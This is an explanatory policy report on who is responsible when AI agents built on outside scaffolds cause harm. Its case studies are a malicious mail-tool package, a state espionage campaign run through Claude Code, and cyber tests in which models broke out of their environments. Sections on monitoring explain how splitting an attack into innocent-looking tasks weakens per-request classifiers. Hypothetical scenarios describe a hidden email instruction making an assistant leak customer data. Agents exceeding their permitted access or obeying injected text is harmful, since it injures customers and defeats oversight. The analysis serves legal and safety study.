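Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It guessed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organization leaked 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox reports only 1,643 total downloads before the package was removed, about one week's worth at Koi's rate, and some of those were presumably of clean versions. Koi also sells protection against such packages, so its estimate is best read as a rough upper guess.

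Anthropic's option to pin tool descriptions wouldn't have helped, because the attacker changed only the code. Pinning the package version would have protected anyone who had chosen 1.0.15, but not someone who first installed the package on September 18.

### The four cases compared

| | Espionage campaign | OpenClaw inbox | Cyber tests | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the scaffold? | The attackers, around Claude Code | An open-source project; Yue configured it | AISI and Irregular | Various application builders; an impostor supplied the server |
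| What had the model's developer reviewed? | Cyber capabilities; no test of a similar framework reported | Unclear | The tests were part of the review | No review of the server reported |
| What changed? | Conduct, and probably capability | Conduct and exposure | Mainly exposure | Exposure |
| Who noticed, and how soon? | Anthropic; delay unknown | Yue, immediately | AISI in three days; Anthropic in up to about three months | Koi, within nine days |
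| What did the developer do? | Banned accounts, warned victims, improved classifiers | Unclear | Reviewed testing arrangements; Anthropic also halted training temporarily | No response reported |

### What a developer can do after release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor API traffic, use classifiers to flag or block requests, and suspend accounts. Anthropic used all three against the espionage campaign. Suspension works against any scaffold, because a scaffold is useless without a model. But the attackers can open new accounts or switch to a rival's model, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only their use of Claude.

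A developer can also restrict particular tools. If its own system connects to MCP servers for customers, it can refuse to contact an address it knows is malicious. This wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which users installed themselves. The developer could still have searched API requests for the package's tool definitions and warned the customers who sent them. But the impostor had copied Postmark's code, so its definitions were probably the same as the genuine server's, and blocking them would have cut off that server's users too.

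Splitting an attack into tasks weakens classifiers that check each request separately. Suppose a classifier flags one in 1,000 of the attackers' innocent-looking tasks. Over 3,000 tasks, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). But a legitimate security firm that sends the same kinds of task would be flagged just as often. To tell the two apart, the developer has to look at an account's requests together and find out whose systems the customer is testing.

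Developers have difficulty examining requests together outside their own products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that the company has no reliable way to link independent API requests into sessions. This would also be a problem in a case like Yue's. If compaction removed her instruction, the later requests would look like an ordinary inbox cleanup, and a monitor would have to connect them to a much earlier request to detect that anything was wrong.

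Actions on the customer's machine are even harder for the model's developer to detect. OpenAI's monitoring of all tool-using requests to GPT-6 Astra could catch an agent's request to forward invoices to a stranger, but not a mail tool that forwards them by itself, because that action never passes through the model. Protection against such a tool has to come from the customer, the registry or a security firm such as Koi.

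With downloadable models, the developer loses nearly all of these controls. Someone who runs the weights on their own computers needs no account, sends the developer no traffic, and can remove any filter that came with the model. Testing before release therefore matters more for such models, but US officials told developers in August 2026 that a planned voluntary testing program would not cover downloadable models, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

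### Missing rates and missing comparisons

Each of these cases became public because someone noticed a problem and someone disclosed it, by choice or under pressure. An agent that sends one wrong price list a month without anyone noticing would probably never appear in such a collection. More reports also don't necessarily mean more incidents. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalog of malware research, links to an Anthropic misuse report from September 2026 with labels for 37 threat groups. The number could reflect more attackers, better detection or a decision to publish more.

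Only the cyber tests have an approximate incident rate. Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000, which is consistent with Irregular's "fewer than 1 in 10,000". But Anthropic's total includes runs outside Irregular's environment, so the rate in that environment must have been higher. Neither figure applies to ordinary customers, who don't usually tell their agents to break into computer systems.

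The cases also differ in how well they isolate the effect of the setup. The comparison is nearly perfect for postmark-mcp, because versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 differed by one line. In the cyber tests, models from four developers went outside the same environment, so the environment was clearly part of the cause, but the vast majority of runs stayed inside it. Yue's test inbox provides only a rough comparison, because the size of the inbox, its contents and perhaps the agent's instructions all changed together. Anthropic didn't report giving Claude the espionage campaign's targets in a plain scaffold, so there is no comparison to show how many of the intrusions depended on the attackers' framework.

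### What Anthropic's API data show

Anthropic's autonomy study covers a large sample of ordinary use but does not count harms. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026, and had Claude classify each one from its context.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Calls on the most complex tasks had some human involvement less often (67%) than calls on the simplest (87%).

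Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified a person who wasn't there. The figure could also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

The averages are a poor guide to the furniture importer's case. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. When the assistant answers the question about order 4417, that reply is one of its four actions, or 25%, compared with an average of 0.8%. The sample is also drawn at random from calls, so agents that make many calls get more weight. If one coding agent makes 200 calls and 50 importers' assistants make four each, the coding agent makes half of the calls but is one of 51 agents.

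Agents like the importer's appear in the data. One group of calls monitored email and alerted people to urgent business messages. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave this group an average of 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The group with the highest risk score among Anthropic's examples, 6.0, involved hidden code for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security evaluations, but it can't confirm this from the traffic. The attackers behind the espionage campaign exploited the same ambiguity by posing as testers.

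Anthropic can measure much more in Claude Code, where it can follow a session from start to finish. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted it more often. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, also only in Claude Code.

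Anthropic wants the industry to develop ways to link API requests into sessions without invading customers' privacy. A simple start would be an optional label that a scaffold attaches to every request in a session, with a note of whether a person or a timer started it. The importer would have little reason to refuse. An attacker would omit the label or invent a new one for each request, so labels would be more useful for detecting accidents than espionage.

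## Who is responsible under contracts and law

Model developers could watch customers' agents more closely, and framework makers could build in more safeguards. Contracts and laws determine whether they have to, and who pays when something goes wrong. The furniture importer has contracts with the model's developer and the freight company, and it uses its agent framework under a free license. The importer's customers have a contract only with the importer.

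### What the parties have agreed

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a contract between a developer and a builder can move liability in either direction. In an indemnity clause, for example, one party promises to cover the other's losses. A six-person firm that signs up online accepts whatever terms the developer wrote, and those terms are unlikely to include a promise to cover the firm's losses.

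Williams and colleagues cite two versions of OpenAI's terms as examples. The business terms of November 2023 disclaimed liability for downstream modifications, and the terms of use of December 2024 forbade customers to circumvent safety features. A ban like the second would apply to the espionage group that disguised its attacks from Claude, but not to the importer, which circumvented nothing and wrote its own instructions without a confirmation policy.

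Software companies also often limit what they owe a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the importer pays $40 a month for API access and a leak costs it $24,000, it could recover at most $480 under such a limit, or 2% of the loss.

Anthropic's contracts limit its liability too. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns Of 'Unknown Legal Risks' From Rogue AI Agents*, the company told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that these limits might be insufficient or unenforceable when a claim involves an agent's autonomous actions. The limits also bind only the people who agreed to them. If the importer's assistant leaks a customer's letter, they don't bind that customer, who never accepted Anthropic's terms.

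The framework's authors promise even less. The MIT License, which many open-source projects use, lets anyone use, change and sell the software, but provides it "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability. Those terms are fair for free software, and few volunteers would publish their work without them. But if the framework drops an instruction when it condenses a long conversation, as Yue believes happened with her inbox, the importer has nobody to complain to.

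### The industry's own division of labor

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) treats agent security as a responsibility shared among five groups. The forum's members are frontier developers, so this is one party's view of how to divide the work.

| Group | In the importer's case | Tasks in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The model's developer | Anticipate likely kinds of deployment; assess general risks; help others add safeguards; keep working on prompt injection, poisoned memory and tool use |
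| Deployers | The importer | Isolate the agent; limit its permissions; monitor it; check inputs and outputs; keep logs where appropriate |
| Tool and harness providers | The freight company and the framework's authors | None |
| Third parties | Websites and merchants that the agent deals with | Possibly detect how much authority an agent has |
| Users | The importer's employees | Decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant |

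Nearly all of these are things the groups "can" do, so nobody breaks a rule by leaving them undone. The developer's tasks also don't include testing the likely deployments or publishing the results. Still, the developers' own association accepts that developers can anticipate how customers will use their models. This would make it harder for a member to argue later that nobody could have foreseen an agent with a mailbox, saved notes and a timer.

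The Frontier Model Forum defines harness providers, which include companies and volunteers, but assigns them no responsibilities, so their cell in the table is empty. This is odd because the Forum itself describes the harness as a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement.

Its most useful advice for the importer concerns three features that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The importer's assistant has all three. One proposed remedy is to give an agent at most two of them, for example by letting it send mail only to approved recipients. For a firm whose assistant answers strangers, that means a person has to deal with everyone who isn't already in the order book. The forum acknowledges this kind of drawback and leaves deployers to weigh it.

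### Models and systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats a model and a system as different things with different providers. Claude and GPT-6 Astra, for example, are general-purpose models. A system is a model combined with other components, such as an interface. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that agents have no formal legal definition of their own, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system.

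According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a downstream company that builds a system on someone else's model takes on the duties for the system, while the model's provider keeps the duties for the model. If the importer operates in the EU, it is probably both the provider and the user of its assistant, because the Act also covers systems that a firm builds for its own use.

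The system duties for an assistant that tracks furniture orders are light. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The importer's assistant should therefore tell customers in its first reply that it is an AI, although this rule does nothing to prevent a leak.

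Much heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act's main rules for the value chain, in Article 25, are part of the law on these systems. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or creates it by changing an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. The provider must have written agreements with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt from the agreement rule, unless they are general-purpose models. These rules don't help the importer, since its assistant isn't high-risk, but an agency that used the same framework to screen applicants would have to consider them once the high-risk duties apply.

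The split also affects who enforces the rules. According to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU's AI Office enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices for systems whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities cover most others. The AI Office would therefore oversee dots, OpenAI's own always-on agents, while a national authority would oversee an importer that built something similar on the same model. The two authorities could talk to each other, but the one overseeing the outside scaffold wouldn't supervise the model.

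### What the model's developer must tell builders

European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what a model's provider must give to companies that integrate the model into their systems:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policies
- technical specifications, including the kinds of input and output it handles
- integration requirements, such as instructions for use and necessary tools
- information on the data used for training, testing and validation

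The provider must provide this without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, a unit of computation).

The documents are meant to help builders understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and a builder could reasonably want more than the European Commission's list contains. For builders who write their own instructions, the most useful fact in OpenAI's system card is probably how much worse GPT-5.6 Sol behaved without a confirmation policy, but the list doesn't include results like this. A developer that wanted to do more than the list requires could add a page listing the safeguards that no longer apply when a customer uses the model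 outside the developer's products, and the tests it ran without them.

### A rule about other people's scaffolds

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The Code's safety chapter addresses third-party scaffolds much more directly than the companies' own frameworks do. Signatories should elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. Their elicitation should also match the model's expected context of use, for instance by using equivalent scaffolds and tools. To determine that context, a signatory considers how it plans to integrate the model into systems. It also considers any integrations of similar models that it knows about, if it can't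 rule out similar use of its own model.

OpenClaw is a good test case for the rule because it is well known and no developer could rule out that customers will connect a new model to it. On a plain reading, a signatory should therefore test its new model either in OpenClaw or in a scaffold of its own with the same features, including tools, saved notes and a timer.

The rule has two limits. It applies only to evaluations of systemic risks, which are large in scale, so a developer doesn't have to test whether its model leaks a furniture firm's letters. It also depends on what the developer knows, and a developer that never looks at its customers' scaffolds can claim ignorance of them. That claim isn't credible for the most popular frameworks, but it could be for an unusual agent that a few hundred companies use.

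According to *EU's general purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, signatories to the Code must also consider developments outside their own model, such as research on scaling and more efficient computation, rather than assess the model in isolation.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model providers that don't meet their duties. The system cards for recent models don't show whether developers follow the elicitation rule, because they often don't name the scaffold or mention memory. Developers may give the AI Office unpublished details.

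### Why a scaffold counts as zero

A company that changes someone else's model can become the provider of the changed model, with a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines set a high threshold for this. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, it depends mainly on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change has that effect if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

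If a model's original training took 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that trains it further becomes a provider when it uses more than about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies modifying someone else's model often don't know the original figure. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. Very few companies will reach even that lower threshold, since fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute.

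Adding a scaffold uses no training computation, so it scores zero on the EU's test, however good the scaffold is. It may use a lot of computation when it runs, as Land's puzzle solver did, but the test doesn't count that.

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its builder has made a system and hasn't modified a model. A regulator would have to overcome that distinction to argue that a scaffold significantly changes the model's capabilities, which is the central question. The regulator might have some room to do so, because the one-third figure is only indicative, and the European Commission says that its guidelines aren't legally binding and that every case needs its own assessment.

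For most builders this is the right outcome. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for systemic risk, including notifying the Commission. Those duties would be unreasonable for a six-person furniture business. But this outcome also means that if an outside scaffold makes a model much more dangerous, only the original developer has a duty to assess the systemic risk, and it may never have seen the scaffold.

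### Product liability from December 2026

The AI Act sets out what companies must do in advance, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation once a product has caused damage. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

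The directive treats software as a product. A company that sells an agent is its manufacturer, and the model inside can be a component. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, a person injured by the agent may be able to claim from the model's developer as well as the seller. Neither company can use a contract to exclude its liability to that person, so a liability cap in the API terms would not block the claim.

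Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others can also become liable as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if product safety rules classify it that way. Where there is no such rule, it is substantial if it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment. Developers publish instructions for attaching tools to their models, so they would struggle to argue that they didn't foresee a customer adding a mail tool.

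The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product that it sells, the company is liable for any defect in it.

The directive does little for victims of a data leak. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property and data used for professional purposes. A family may have a claim if an agent wipes its photo archive, but not for the loss of privacy alone if the agent sends the photos to a stranger. Yue's case would depend on whether her 200 emails were private or for work.

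### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train very large models. These companies must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a report on each new model before releasing it. The largest must also publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The model report includes intended uses and any general restrictions on use, which is the closest the law comes to addressing downstream builders. A company that only adds a scaffold hasn't trained a model, so the law doesn't apply to it.

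SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk but lets them choose the method. A developer could comply with a framework that ignored third-party scaffolds, as long as it published the framework and followed it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents in which a model evades the control of its *user*, so a hijacked customer agent could count if it contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage.

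The final version of New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's SB 53. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Both laws apply to the companies that train the models, and a leak at a furniture firm is far too small to fall under either.

### What the lawsuits may settle

Ordinary liability law covers smaller harms, but US courts have hardly begun to apply it to agents. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that civil suits would most likely rest on negligence, so the plaintiff would have to show that a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Possible defendants include the company that created the agent, the one that deployed it and the one whose systems it breached, and these companies could then sue each other.

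Each incident that becomes public makes foreseeability easier to prove. OpenAI can point to its warning to builders about malicious MCP servers in its defense, but a plaintiff can use the same warning to show that OpenAI knew about the danger. A court would probably ask what else OpenAI could reasonably have done and how much it would have cost.

Two suits over the July attack on Hugging Face may answer some of these questions. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order changes in how the company develops AI (The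 Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The suit may fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The plaintiff is the nonprofit, not Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked. The nonprofit claims the attack harmed it by forcing it to spend time educating regulators and the public, and a court may find that harm too indirect.

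California's attorney general followed with a lawsuit on November 16. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegations that OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

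OpenAI made those models and also ran the agents, so neither case requires the court to divide responsibility between a developer and an independent builder. The nonprofit's case is still relevant because it invokes section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" means that the furniture importer can't blame its assistant any more than OpenAI can. The law removes only this defense, and a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

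Federal law is less clear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires intent. No court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a person directing it, according to law firms cited by The Indian Express. In August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under this law against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly accessed private customer accounts. Those agents acted for human users, as most customers' agents do.

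Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) covers the warning in Anthropic's prospectus. One open question, according to NDTV Profit, is whether the law will treat agents as products, services or something else. Another is whether an agent's actions can bind the customer who deployed it. For example, it's unclear whether the importer would have to honor a 40% discount that its assistant promised a buyer for a late delivery. Prospectuses list risks that may never occur, so the warning isn't a prediction. But Anthropic probably has no confident answer, since it told investors that the law was unsettled.

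### Should the law regulate downstream builders?

Williams and colleagues explicitly count scaffolding as a modification of a model, which the EU's compute test does not. By their definition, anyone who builds an agent on a model they didn't train is a downstream developer, including the importer and the espionage group. Williams and colleagues compare three policies: placing duties on downstream developers, placing duties on the model's developer concerning what downstream developers might do, and adding no new regulation but issuing voluntary guidance or clarifying how liability law applies.

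The case for regulating builders directly is that a builder can remove a safeguard that a developer added to meet its legal duties. A regulator who can act only against the developer cannot stop the builder. With direct duties, honest builders would also know what they should do. Even a light duty, such as registration, would let regulators know who is building what.

One argument against the rules is the number of organizations they would cover. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Small firms would bear the highest costs relative to their size, and many might ignore the rules because they expected nobody to check. They may also be unable to comply, because an importer can't find out through an API whether its instructions have weakened the model's training. It has no direct access to the model and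 little information on how the developer made it.

Duties for the model's developer avoid most of these problems. A law could make developers:

- test how likely modifications change the risk
- leave a safety margin for those modifications
- vet customers before allowing risky ones
- state in the contract which changes fall outside the conditions they tested

But no developer can predict every scaffold, and these duties are mostly impractical for models whose weights anyone can download. Williams and colleagues also worry that developers would respond by forbidding useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods. A developer that competes with its own customers might be willing to forbid such modifications.

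They recommend starting with guidance and with duties for developers. Regulators should then watch for harm and regulate some builders if necessary. Under their sketch, a builder would have duties only if the law already covered the original model and the builder either had knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Signs of such a risk would include a warning from the developer, heavy use of computation, and a large gain on tasks relevant to high-risk fields. The builder would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

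This is a better test for scaffolds than the EU's, because a builder can meet it without doing any model training. A company whose agent framework raised a model's hacking score from 40% to 69% should qualify. The importer shouldn't, since it didn't knowingly alter any safeguard and made nothing more dangerous than an assistant that answers mail. Cases between these two depend on what the builder had reason to believe, which rewards builders for not running tests. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking what a competent builder should have known, though that would place some burden on small firms.

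In March 2025, Williams and colleagues called verifiable cases of concrete harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". The espionage campaign and the postmark-mcp package have appeared since, but neither makes a strong case for regulating builders. State-sponsored hackers wouldn't have registered, and the impostor who published the package was already breaking the law. Regulation would do more to restrain careless builders than hostile ones, but the best-documented cases of carelessness so far are security tests that developers themselves commissioned.

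The paper's most practical idea is that a builder could meet its duty by staying within the limits of the developer's own safety argument. The developer would have to publish those limits in words that a non-specialist builder, such as a furniture importer, can follow. Examples are "we tested this model with a person approving each payment" and "we have not tested it with memory that lasts between sessions". This would take the developer very little effort, and no builder would have to write its own safety case.

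### Who answers for the importer's leak

Suppose the importer has 400 customers, some of them in the EU. One night, an email arrives with a hidden instruction, and when the timer fires, the assistant sends a stranger the customer list, including names, addresses and order histories. The firm finds out four days later, when a customer complains about a fake invoice.

The importer has the most legal duties to its customers. Because it decides why and how to use their data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to keep the data reasonably secure. It has 72 hours after discovering the leak to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, it must tell them too. US state laws on data breaches usually cover more sensitive details, such as Social Security numbers, so they may not apply to addresses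 and furniture orders.

To argue that the importer was careless, a lawyer for the customers would point out that its assistant had private data, read mail from strangers and could write to anyone without approval. The industry's own advice was to avoid that combination. The importer could reply that it had followed a public tutorial and used ordinary features. A court might have some sympathy, but the importer was still responsible for the customers' data under the GDPR.

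The developer owes the importer what the contract promises and, in the EU, documentation that explains the model's limitations. If that documentation covered prompt injection, the developer has probably met this duty. It owes the importer's customers much less, because they have no contract with it and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover loss of privacy alone. They could try a negligence claim, since developers publish how often such attacks succeed against their models and plainly foresee that some will. The developer would answer that it had trained the model to resist, issued a warning, and had no control over the mail tool.

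The framework's volunteers have no legal obligations to anyone. The freight company did nothing wrong in this version of the scenario. The stranger is clearly liable and has probably committed a crime, but it may not be possible to find him.

Suppose instead that the leak came from a mail tool that secretly copied every message, as postmark-mcp did. The model worked as intended, so a claim against its developer would very likely fail. The importer still has the same duties to its customers. Its best claim is against the tool's author, who may be anonymous and bankrupt.

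Some work that could have prevented these leaks wasn't clearly anyone's duty.

| What could have helped | Who was able to do it | Who had to |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model with a mailbox, saved notes and a timer | The developer | The developer, but only for systemic risks and only if it follows the Code of Practice |
| Requiring approval by default before mail goes to a new address | The framework's authors | Nobody |
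| Checking a mail tool before listing it | The registry | Nobody, as far as the importer is concerned |
| Noticing that an agent is sending a customer list to a stranger | The developer, from API traffic | Nobody, for a leak of this size |
| Limiting what the assistant can read and send | The importer | The importer |
| Telling customers about the leak | The importer | The importer, for customers in the EU |

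Clear duties fall mainly on the importer, which has six employees and knows the least about AI. The law has some reason to do this, because the importer chose the tools, has the relationship with the customers, and can limit the assistant's permissions without understanding the model. But the importer, like every other firm that uses the same framework, has to set those limits correctly on its own.

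A safe default setting in an agent framework would protect everyone who uses it. Making the volunteers who maintain the framework legally responsible for that setting would probably lead many to stop publishing. Model developers earn money whenever such a framework calls their models, so they have a good reason to pay for the work, but no law yet requires them to.
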